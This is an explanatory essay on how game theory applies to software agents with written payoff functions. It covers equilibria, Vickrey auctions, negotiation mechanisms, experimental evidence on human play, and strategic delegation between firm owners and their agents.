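# How game-theoretic models apply to artificial agents with explicit utility functions

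## What a game-theoretic model assumes, and why programs seemed to fit it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and economists, political scientists and biologists have used it since. A game-theoretic model describes each player by a payoff function, also called a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The player prefers the option with the higher expected number.

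Nobody can directly observe a utility function in a person. A program seems easier, because its designers may have written the function themselves, as the quantity the program is to maximise, and a computer can often calculate expected utilities exactly. Since the early 1990s, economists and computer scientists have argued on these grounds that game theory suits programs better than people, whose behaviour it often predicts badly.

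### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A situation is a game when the other side reacts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill has to know the rock's mass and the hill's slope, but someone who wants to kick a person down it also has to consider what that person expects, whether the person will dodge, and what may follow.

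A game-theoretic model specifies the players, the actions open to each, the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions, and what each player knows when choosing. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) treat any individual or group that makes a decision as a player. They distinguish the game, which specifies what the players can do and what they want, from its solution, which describes the outcomes that may emerge. What players know depends largely on timing. They may choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, or in sequence, with full or partial knowledge of earlier moves. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose.

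In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a payoff function records how a player evaluates a consequence, such as receiving money, winning, or feeling guilty. This evaluation is easy to confuse with the prize itself.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it the following payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell:

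| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

They also give an example with the same structure. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Whatever the other fund does, each does better by cleaning its own streets. If both do so, each gets 30,000 units, but each would get 40,000 if both spent their money on the climate.

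A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. In the table, if player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other (here, strictly better) whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 4 by switching, even though both players prefer it to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

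A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *p*. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from defecting. Defecting yields one unit more at every value of *p*, so a player gains nothing by mixing in this game.

In other games, the only stable strategy is to mix, choosing among options at random with set probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. The pursuer could predict any bridge that the fugitive singled out by reasoning. If the fugitive wants only to survive and the pursuer wants only to prevent it,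 the equilibrium probabilities are those that make each side indifferent among its options. The fugitive takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121 (about 30%), the bridge with rocks with probability 40/121 (about 33%) and the bridge with cobras with probability 45/121 (about 37%). The pursuer waits at the safe bridge most often, with probability 49/121 (about 40%). The fugitive survives about 60% of the time, and neither side can improve its odds by changing only its own plan.

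An equilibrium strategy is best against the other strategies in the same equilibrium, but may do poorly against anything else. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz grants that Nash equilibrium has become a standard tool for analysing multi-agent systems, but denies that it solves game theory's major challenges.

### What the theory requires of a player

Osborne and Rubinstein name two basic assumptions. The first is that decision-makers pursue well-defined objectives, which are set outside the model and so do not change during play. The second is that they take into account what they know or expect about the behaviour of others. Both assumptions implicitly require the player to work out correctly which strategy is best given its preferences and expectations.

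How much each requirement matters depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's expectations don't matter, because defection is best whatever the other player does. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another game, the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the best choice depends almost entirely on expectations. Two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. An agent's payoff is that lower level, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the two choices tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that expects the other to choose 7 does better with 6, which earns it 10. One that expects 6 does better with 5, and so on until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. An agent should go all the way to 0 only if it expects the other to follow this reasoning to the end. Against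 a partner who will choose 7, choosing 0 earns 4, while choosing 6 earns 10.

A program can meet the requirement of fixed preferences if its designers write the payoff function into it. For example, delivery robots might be allowed to swap parcels before they set out. A robot's payoff from a deal can be the distance it would have travelled alone minus the distance it travels under the deal, so a deal that shortens its trip from five miles to three has a payoff of 2. The program defines this payoff exactly, and the same deal will have the same payoff tomorrow.

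A program's design can only partly guarantee correct computation. A program can check every cell of a four-cell or a sixty-four-cell table, but many games of practical interest are far too large for any machine to search completely. Correct expectations are harder to guarantee, because writing one's own program carefully doesn't determine what the other side's program will do. The designers of the rules can sometimes remove this difficulty by choosing a game in which every player has a dominant strategy.

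### The second-price auction

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin illustrated this with an imaginary telephone that auctions each long-distance call. Each carrier's computer submits a price per minute, and the lowest bidder gets the call. MCI might accept as little as 18 cents, AT&T 20 and Sprint 23.

If the winner receives what it bid, MCI has a reason to bid above 18. If it guesses that nobody else will bid below 22, it will bid 21. If that guess is wrong and AT&T bids 20, AT&T wins the call even though MCI could have carried it for less. Each company also has a reason to pay programmers to model its rivals' bidding and find out which of the rivals' switching stations are down, though this work doesn't make calls cheaper to carry.

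Under a different payment rule, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. MCI bids 18 and receives 20. If it had bid 17 or 19, it would still have received 20, because its own bid decides only whether it wins. If it had bid 21, it would have lost a profitable call. A very low bid doesn't help either. If MCI had bid 1 cent and a rival 10, MCI would have won the call and carried it at a loss of 8 cents a minute. So each carrier does best to bid its true minimum, whatever it believes about the others. The customer pays 20 cents a minute instead of 18.

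Economists call this a Vickrey auction. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, gives a short proof for the more familiar version, in which bidders buy an item and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Let bidder 1 value the item at *v*₁ and bid *b*₁, against a rival's bid of *b*₂. The bidder's expected payoff is

Prob(*b*₁ > *b*₂) × (*v*₁ − *b*₂).

The bidder wants the probability of winning to be as high as possible if the bracket is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Bidding *b*₁ = *v*₁ makes that probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. This holds however the rival chooses *b*₂, so a bidder doesn't need to predict the rival's bid well or do much computation.

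Bidding programs have since given the point some practical support. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, Parkes, a computer scientist, recalls the auctions for advertising space beside search results. When advertisers paid what they bid, they built robots that bid just enough to hold their place on the page. Bids rose and fell in sawtooth cycles, and the constant adjustment overloaded the search engines' systems. Google moved to charging each advertiser the next-highest bid, and the cycles settled down. (A search page sells several positions at once, so Varian's proof for a single item does not carry over exactly, and some strategic bidding can still pay.)

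### The claim that programs fit better than people

Shoham, another computer scientist, traces his field's interest in game theory partly to the internet, which called for the analysis of systems that span many parties, each with its own information and interests. *Consenting Agents* (Rosenschein, 1993) proposes that decision theory and game theory should supply the standards for designing the environments in which such parties' machines negotiate. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the fullest account of why the theory should fit. Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that people are not always rational and need not have consistent preferences. Automated agents can be rational and consistent, with a definite attitude to risk and no emotions, and they can carry an explicit measure of utility that the program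 actually uses.

In game theory, a strategy specifies in advance what a player will do in every situation that could arise. This is a far-fetched description of people, since hardly anyone considers every alternative before an encounter and then sticks to the plan. It is almost literally true of a program, because the strategy is the code that the designer loads before the encounter starts.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein claimed only that automated agents come closer than humans, in certain ways, to game theory's ideal. Neither humans nor programs have the unlimited reasoning power that the theory often assumes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also asked which rules a group of companies should adopt, given that each company would then program its agent to do as well as possible under them, whereas game theorists usually ask how people will play a given game.

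In their postmen example, two delivery agents arrive at a post office with a sack of letters each, and may redistribute the letters before they leave. All the addresses lie on a loop 8 units long, and either agent would have to travel 8 units to deliver its own letters alone. One trip round the loop delivers everything, so the agents toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each expects to travel 4 units. But if agent 1's designer has programmed it to hide a letter for a nearby address, it would have to travel only 6 units to deliver its declared letters alone, so no acceptable deal can send it on an 8-unit trip. Agent 2 therefore makes the whole trip, and agent 1 travels just 2 units to deliver the hidden letter.

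The rules can take that gain away by having the agents agree on a probability *p* that agent 1 makes the full round, set to maximise the product of their declared gains. Agent 1's declared gain is 6 − 8*p* and agent 2's is 8*p*, so the product is largest at *p* = 3/8. Agent 1 then travels 8 units with probability 3/8 and 2 units otherwise, an average of 4.25, which is more than the 4 it could have had by reporting honestly. Because the payoffs are written down, designers can do this arithmetic before anyone builds an agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under all-or-nothing deals of this kind, an agent never gains by misreporting in problems where an extra task adds no more work to a large workload than to a smaller one contained in it, but they find that in a broader class of problems an agent can often gain by inventing decoy tasks.

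Varian reached a similar view from economics and credited earlier work for the idea. He wrote that critics had rightly objected to game theory's "hyper-rational" picture of human behaviour, but that the same picture might be an appropriate model of software, which "presumably" computes much better than people do. He assumed this advantage and offered no test of the claim, to which he mostly added two warnings.

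One warning is that a program buying for its owner can expose the most the owner would pay. The owner is the person or firm that designs, instructs or deploys an agent and bears the results. The program needs that maximum to buy well, but a seller who learns it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below it and capture almost the whole benefit of the trade. People can usually keep such a number to themselves. The other warning is that an agent's behavior can reveal its owner's limit even when nobody can inspect the number directly. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts, and so get the goods for barely more than the minimum.

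Varian's remedy was to use rules that make it safe to tell the truth. He describes a generalised Vickrey auction in which each participant pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. Suppose two bidders want three identical units. The first values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the second at 9, 7 and 6. Total value is highest when the first bidder gets two units and the second gets one. Without the first bidder, the second would get all three, worth 22 instead of 9, so the first pays 13. By the same reasoning, the second pays 5. Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy. The revelation principle is a more general result. If a set of rules can achieve an outcome when participants send their best messages, another set can achieve it by collecting their payoff functions and computing those messages for them.

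This works for a single transaction. It works less well for an agent that trades repeatedly with the same seller because, as Varian concedes in a footnote, records of past behaviour can be used to estimate what a buyer will pay. Bidders can also exploit badly drafted rules. When Australia auctioned satellite-television licences in 1993, a company called Ucom submitted the highest bid for one of them, A$212 million, and several of the next-highest. It defaulted on one bid after another and finally paid A$117 million. No software was involved, but a program that maximises a written payoff function would have every reason to exploit the same gap in the rules.

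Parkes and the computer scientist Michael Wellman took up the question twenty years after Varian, in a 2015 article in *Science*. They describe artificial intelligence research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, and treat how well the theory fits such machines as an empirical question. Parkes told Harvard Magazine that no AI will ever be perfectly rational, since some computational problems will always be intractable, and that AI may depart from rationality "in its own ways, differently from people". If so, researchers can't rely on the human biases that behavioural economists have catalogued to tell where programs will go wrong. The magazine gives the example of a 2011 price war between pricing robots on Amazon, which left an out-of-print biology text about flies on sale for $23 million.

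The older, more confident view still appears in recent work. Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, write that traditional game theory seems more suitable for "super-rational AI agents" than for human groups. They don't test this claim, but use it to motivate a model of people. In that model a player maximises δ*U* + (1 − δ)*D*, where *U* is the payoff the player would have on calm reflection, *D* is a distortion such as anger or guilt, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of rationality. They apply it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which guilt subtracts 1 from the distortion term of anyone who defects. With the payoffs in the table above, defection against a cooperator is worth 5δ − 1 and cooperation 3δ; against a defector the values are 2δ − 1 and 0. Defection is better in both cases when δ is above one half, and cooperation when it is below. The same payoffs therefore support opposite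 predictions depending on δ, which is not in the table. In this model, saying that AI agents suit the standard theory means assuming that their δ is 1, which needs to be tested.

### What a modeller has to settle

For a particular artificial agent, the general claim leaves these questions open.

1. How well does the theory predict people? "Better than people" means little without a measure of how people do.
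2. Who is the player? Zlotkin and Rosenschein equate an agent's welfare with its designer's. Varian's purchasing agent can follow its instructions and still hand its owner's money to the seller.
3. What are the payoffs? An agent's stated objective, the function written in its code or training set-up, may differ from its effective payoff function, the one that best describes what it in fact chooses.
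4. Is one payoff function enough to describe the agent's choices?
5. What changes when the player is deterministic, or meets a copy of itself? Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that copying is normal for software, whereas most people never face a duplicate.
6. What changes when each player can read the other's code before it acts?
7. How should the model treat an agent that has too little time, memory or computing power to find its best action exactly?
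8. Do models built in this way predict what programs with written objectives do? And do they predict the behaviour of agents that act through a large language model, which have no written payoff function that they maximise?

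## How well the models predict people

How well the theory predicts people varies greatly from game to game. In an early success for the theory, Vernon Smith found in 1962 that when buyers and sellers can all post and accept offers openly, prices soon settle where supply meets demand, even if the traders know little about the market. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts this result among many that are less favorable to the theory. The best-known failures come from games with only two players and a few choices.

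### Games in which expectations should not matter

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who wants only the highest payoff should defect, whatever the partner is likely to do. When the payoffs are money, about half of people cooperate. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 1,609 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk each played one of eight versions of the game once for money. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the version. In a separate experiment, students at the University of Nottingham played all eight versions without learning any results until the end, and between 28% and 49% cooperated. One version paid 600 for defecting on a cooperator, 500 each for mutual cooperation, 200 each for mutual defection and 20 for cooperating with a defector. Those payoffs are close in relative size to those in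 the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and 64% of the workers and 45% of the students cooperated.

Cooperation was more common when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. If people simply maximised money, the sizes of the payoffs wouldn't matter as long as their order stayed the same. Among the workers who played once, each extra ten percentage points of confidence that the partner would cooperate was also associated with a rise of nearly six points in the probability of cooperating.

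Researchers disagree about which other payoffs matter. Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that risk, meaning how much a player could lose by cooperating alone, best explained the differences in cooperation among one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reran the analysis on the 36 games that met their stricter definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of risk was no longer significant, though 36 games is a small sample.

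The average cooperation rate is a little lower across a broader range of games. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, by Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, pooled American experiments on social dilemmas in general, including games that the same people play repeatedly. According to Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, the cooperation rate among young adults in the 511 experiments rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017.

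In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Most responders turn down offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

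Given those rejections, a proposer who cares only about money may still do best by making a generous offer. A proposer who offers $20 out of $100 will keep the other $80 less than half the time, so the offer earns them less than $40 on average. Offering $40 earns more than that if at least two-thirds of responders accept. A responder who rejects an offer, by contrast, clearly gives up money, because the outcome no longer depends on anyone else's choice.

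Matching systems test whether people play a dominant strategy outside stylised games. American hospitals recruit new doctors using a procedure devised by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Each applicant submits a ranked list of programmes and is put forward to the first one on it. Each programme provisionally holds the candidates it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who go forward to their next choices. It can later drop a candidate it is holding for one it prefers. No placement is final until the rejections stop, so an applicant loses nothing by trying for a long shot first, and an honest ranking is a dominant strategy.

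Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar task, with rewards for doing well, immediately after the students took part in the real match. 23% of the students misreported their preferences. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer) found the same error in real applications. A large fraction of highly educated applicants ranked an unfunded place above a funded place in the same programme. The organisers had told them in several ways that honest ranking was safe, that nobody would publish their lists, and that the funding had no conditions. Weaker applicants made this choice more often.

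In *Clearinghouses for two-sided matching*, Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) ran the Gale–Shapley procedure in a laboratory. Proposers often skipped partners they preferred. Only 48% of the outcomes were stable, meaning that no two people preferred each other to the partners they got. Most of the stable outcomes were the best ones for the receiving side, whereas honest play by everyone leads to the best stable outcome for the proposers. People with a dominant strategy don't need to predict what others will do, but they still have to recognise the strategy and trust it.

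### Games in which everything depends on expectations

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each choose a number, and both receive the lower of the two. The agent who chose the lower number also gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. If both choose the same number above 0, either agent can gain by choosing one less, so no such pair is an equilibrium. Ruling out unequal choices and mixed strategies takes a slightly longer argument.

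Suppose that in some equilibrium a player sometimes picks a number above 0. Let *h* be the highest number either player ever picks, and say player 1 picks it. Let *m* be the highest number player 2 ever picks.

1. If *m* is lower than *h*, player 1 should pick *m* whenever it would have picked *h*. When player 2 picks *m*, player 1 then gets *m* + 2 instead of *m*. When player 2 picks something lower, player 1 gets that lower number either way.
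2. If *m* equals *h*, player 1 should pick *h* − 1 instead. When player 2 picks *h*, player 1 gets *h* + 3 instead of *h* + 2. When player 2 picks *h* − 1, player 1 gets *h* + 1 instead of *h* − 1. Against anything lower, nothing changes.

So *h* is never a best response, and no such equilibrium exists. Only 0 against 0 remains, and it is an equilibrium because an agent that moves away from it gets 0 instead of 2.

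Standard learning algorithms reach the same outcome without that proof. Conitzer and Oesterheld list no-regret learning, gradient ascent and Q-learning with random exploration. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Against a partner that usually picks 7, its estimate for 6 rises above its estimate for 7. Once both programs have moved to 6, their estimates for 5 rise above their estimates for 6 in the same way.

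The two agents end up with 2 each instead of 9, and the users of their service get quality 0 instead of 7. In this game, agents that fit the theory better produce worse results for themselves and their users. A pair that stopped reasoning after a step or two would do much better.

The beauty contest calls for the same kind of step-by-step reasoning, and thousands of people have played it. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick a number above 67, since two-thirds of the average can't be higher. If nobody picks a number above 67, nobody should pick one above 44, and so on down to 0.

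Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared contests in which entrants tried to guess two-thirds of the average entry. The contests ran in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, and drew about 7,900 entries. The average entries were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1 respectively. Entries clustered around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium (1 in the Spanish contest, where numbers started at 1). About 13% of entrants chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the undergraduates in four laboratory sessions in Bonn. In groups of game theorists and experimental economists, or of students taking a game theory course, 20% to 40% chose it.

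The equilibrium was a losing choice in all three newspapers' contests, where the winning numbers were 13, 17 and 14.7. ChessBase's *6000 che players took part in our beauty contest* quotes the game theorist Reinhard Selten: "game theory is for proving theorems, not for playing games". Some entrants expected the equilibrium to lose. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 entrants to the German contest who had explained the reasoning that leads to the equilibrium, and found that 29 of them chose a higher number because they expected others to stop reasoning earlier. Another 21 entrants had run a trial contest among friends, relatives or classmates. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants.

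### Level-k reasoning and quantal response

Behavioural game theorists have tried to fix the theory by changing either what players expect or how accurately they respond. Level-k models change the expectations. A level-0 player picks arbitrarily, which in the beauty contest gives an average of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0 by choosing about 33, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 by choosing about 22, and a level-3 player chooses about 15. These numbers match the first two clusters of guesses in the newspaper contests well and the third less clearly. Nagel and colleagues found nobody in the written comments who stopped after exactly four steps, because people who got past two or three steps reasoned all the way to the equilibrium.

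The model's predictions depend on what level-0 players do, which the modeller has to specify. In the Traveler's Dilemma, if level-0 players pick at random, the best responses are 3 and 4, each worth 4.5 on average, and each further level picks one lower. If level-0 players pick the top number instead, level 1 picks 6 and level 2 picks 5.

Level-k models can improve prediction a good deal. Nagel and colleagues describe a study by Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy of twenty games with three actions per player. When a single rule had to describe everyone, level 1 predicted far more choices correctly than the rules that select among equilibria. When the model allowed different players to follow different rules, including those equilibrium rules did not improve its predictions.

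Quantal response models let players make mistakes, with expensive mistakes less common than cheap ones. In the usual form, a player picks action *a* with probability

e^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ e^(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a*, the sum runs over every available action *b*, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the choices approach exact best responses. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also has correct expectations about how often the others will err. This makes high numbers in the Traveler's Dilemma easier to understand. Against a partner who picks 7, picking 7 instead of 6 earns 9 instead of 10, a cheap mistake, and if both players make it often, high numbers pay well.

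Quantal response explains behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma less well. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defection always earns one unit more than cooperation, so the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^λ). A cooperation rate of 45% requires a λ of about 0.2, which means players choose almost at random. No value of λ produces a rate above 50%, in this or any other version of the game. Yet in two of the eight versions in Gächter and colleagues' one-play experiment, more than 60% of the workers cooperated. Errors of this kind couldn't explain those rates if the money payoffs were the players' real payoffs.

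### What a failed prediction refutes

The money payoffs may well differ from the players' real payoffs. Gächter and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how their payoffs relate to utility. The prediction that people will defect assumes that they want only the money and that they correctly choose whatever gets them what they want. When people cooperate, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the result alone.

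Suppose a player who defects on a cooperator loses 2 units of utility from guilt. The 4 in the table becomes a 2, and cooperation is now the best response to cooperation. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so the player does better by cooperating when *p* is above one half. This would explain why people who expect cooperation tend to cooperate. However, a player who felt no guilt would behave in much the same way if they misread the game as one in which both sides do best by matching each other's choice.

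The experiments refute game theory combined with the assumption that people want only money. They don't refute the mathematics, and a defender can always reply that the true payoffs include every motive, but the theory then predicts nothing until somebody measures those payoffs. This reply is harder to make about the matching study, because its funded and unfunded places differ only in the money. It is still possible, since somebody who dreads being turned down might rank the funded place lower to avoid hoping for it.

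People are also hard to predict because the way a game is presented can change how they play. In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) gave people the same bargaining problems in two forms. In one, players exchanged coloured chips that they needed to cross a board and reach a goal. In the other, they saw a table listing the payoffs from each possible exchange. People were more helpful when they played on the board, even though the scores were identical. A payoff function that depends only on the scores can't account for this difference.

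A written payoff function would let an experimenter test the two premises separately. If designers give a program the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 to maximise, and it cooperates in a single game with a stranger, guilt cannot explain the choice. The cause must be its computation, its information or how the code uses the function. The experimenter can also change the payoffs without changing the algorithm, or the algorithm without changing the payoffs, which is impossible with a person. The test depends on the program maximising the function its designers wrote.

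### People who play against computers

A test of whether one person plays an equilibrium strategy normally has to assume that the other players do too. Experimenters can reduce their reliance on this assumption by replacing the other players with computers. March, citing the philosopher of science Francesco Guala, describes computer players as a means of controlling such auxiliary assumptions. The experimenter knows how the program will play and can tell the subject.

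March reviewed 90 experiments in which people played against computers, 54 of which compared play with and without computers. People generally acted more selfishly and more rationally when they faced computers. The clearest attempts to separate social motives from confusion use public-good games, in which each player can keep some money or contribute it to a fund that benefits everyone. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy for a player who cares only about money. The computers usually copy contributions that people made in earlier sessions, and nobody receives the computers' earnings, so players have no obvious reason to be generous or to reciprocate. Contributions fall by about half when computers replace the other players, so researchers have attributed roughly half of ordinary giving to social motives and the rest to confusion.

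That division is approximate. Some people may want to be generous to the experimenter, who keeps the computers' earnings. Simpler instructions reduce the share of contributions due to confusion, and people contribute more when the computers' earnings go to other participants.

Experiments with computer players also show how much people's behavior depends on their expectations about others. In a 2017 study that March includes, Akiyama and colleagues set up a market in which each person traded only with programs and knew that the programs followed the equilibrium strategy. Mispricing was half as large as in markets made up of people. In auctions, by contrast, several studies found that replacing rival bidders with computers made little difference to overbidding, so wrong expectations can't be the main reason people bid too much.

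People can often learn to exploit the programs. In an experiment by Duersch and colleagues, human players outperformed several simple learning rules, including one that responds to the opponent's average past play, but they couldn't beat a program that imitated successful choices.

Programs built on equilibrium theory have also done badly against people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes one that negotiated a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. Its equilibrium strategy was to never change its offers, which frustrated the people negotiating with it, and the talks often ended without a deal. In another bargaining game, the equilibrium program made very selfish final offers, which people mostly rejected, and it scored lower than people did. A program that had learned from data how people make and answer offers outscored both people and the equilibrium program.

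People come closer to the theory's predictions when they write programs to play for them. Manistersky and colleagues, whose study is also in March's review, asked people to program agents to bargain on their behalf and let them revise the agents between rounds. The agents improved from round to round and approached the game's equilibrium.

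## Deciding whether the player is the program or its owner

In Manistersky's experiment, people programmed agents to bargain for them. This involved two games, one played by the agents, which followed rules they couldn't change, and one played by their owners, who moved by choosing an agent.

An owner who wants profit does not always do best with an agent that maximises profit, because an agent with a different objective may draw a better reaction from other agents. Economists call the use of such an agent strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a bargainer can get a better deal by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from their own. In 1985, John Vickers applied this idea to firms whose owners hire managers, as did Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* in 1987.

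### Two firms and their agents

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Each firm has an agent that decides how much to produce, and the two agents decide at the same time.

If agent 1 maximises profit, it picks *q*₁ to maximise *q*₁(15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − 3). Its best response is *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2, and agent 2 has the same rule with *q*₁ and *q*₂ swapped. Both rules hold only when each agent makes 4 units. The price is then 7, and each firm earns 4 × (7 − 3) = 16.

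Now suppose owner 1 tells its agent to maximise revenue, *q*₁(15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which leaves out the cost. The agent's best response becomes (15 − *q*₂)/2, and the rival's rule is unchanged. Both rules are satisfied when agent 1 produces 6 units and agent 2 produces 3. The price falls to 6, so owner 1 earns 6 × 3 = 18 and owner 2 earns 3 × 3 = 9. Agent 1 produces more than the profit-maximising amount given the rival's output, but owner 1 still gains overall because the rival cuts its output from 4 units to 3.

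Owner 2 can give the same instruction. Two revenue-maximising agents make 5 units each, the price is 5, and each firm earns 10. The owners therefore face this game, with owner 1's profit first in each cell:

| | Owner 2 chooses profit | Owner 2 chooses revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 chooses profit | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Owner 1 chooses revenue | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Choosing revenue is a dominant strategy, and the owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* (Rtischev, 2012) gives general formulas showing that this holds only when costs are low, since a revenue-maximising agent ignores them. With this demand, if both firms had a unit cost above 5, an owner facing a profit-maximising rival would earn less profit by choosing revenue.

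Owners can also choose something in between. Fershtman and Judd let each owner reward a weighted mix of profit and revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. The agent then behaves as if each unit cost 3α. Call this its effective cost, *x*. Two agents with effective costs *x*₁ and *x*₂ settle at

*q*₁ = (15 − 2*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3, with a price of (15 + *x*₁ + *x*₂)/3.

Owner 1 still pays the real cost of 3 per unit, so its profit is

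(6 + *x*₁ + *x*₂)(15 − 2*x*₁ + *x*₂)/9.

This is largest when *x*₁ = (3 − *x*₂)/4. Against a profit-maximising rival, whose *x*₂ is 3, the best *x*₁ is 0, so revenue maximisation is the best reply and 18 is the most owner 1 can get. When both owners choose their best replies, *x* = (3 − *x*)/4, which gives *x* = 0.6. Each agent makes (15 − 0.6)/3 = 4.8 units, the price is 5.4, and each firm earns 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, each owner puts a weight of only 0.2 on profit, although it cares only about profit.

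Each owner earns less than the 16 it would earn if neither distorted its agent's objective, while customers pay 5.4 instead of 7. The effect reverses when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price. Fershtman and Judd find that each owner then wants its agent to charge a high price, because rivals respond by raising theirs, so owners reward their agents for keeping sales low.

Rtischev shows that an owner can also get this behaviour by making the agent overestimate demand, underestimate costs or value output for its own sake. In the example, an agent that maximises profit but works from data in which the price starts at 17.4 instead of 15 makes the same choices as one with an effective cost of 0.6. An observer who sees only the quantities can't tell whether the owner has changed the agent's objective or its data.

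### What the owner has to commit to

Owner 1 gains from switching its agent to maximizing revenue only if the rival reacts. If agent 2 still makes 4 units after the switch, agent 1 makes 5.5, the price is 5.5, and owner 1 earns 13.75 instead of 16.

The owner also has to leave the new objective in place. Once agent 2 has cut its output to 3, owner 1 would earn most by secretly switching its agent's objective back to profit. The agent would then make 4.5 units and earn 20.25, more than the 18 it earns under the new objective. A rival that suspects this has no reason to cut its output.

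Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract. They argue that firms seldom change such contracts, that managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings, and that every owner wants its manager's incentives to be widely known. Rtischev is less confident. He expects firms to have only a few simple goals to choose from, such as profit or revenue, because they have to explain a goal to their staff and stick to it in public. A software owner can set an objective much more precisely, but can also replace it overnight without telling anybody, which makes the commitment harder to believe unless outsiders can inspect the code.

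Delegation can also act as a commitment for people who would otherwise play for themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews public-goods experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions to an agent with a fixed plan, which kept them from changing course in response to others. The review also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat, so it does not reliably increase cooperation.

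### When each game is the right model

A modeller should treat the agents as the players when predicting what they will do with fixed objectives, but must treat the owners as the players when predicting which objectives the agents will have or judging who is better off. The duopoly calculation used both games, first finding the agents' equilibrium for every pair of objectives and then using the resulting profits as the owners' payoffs.

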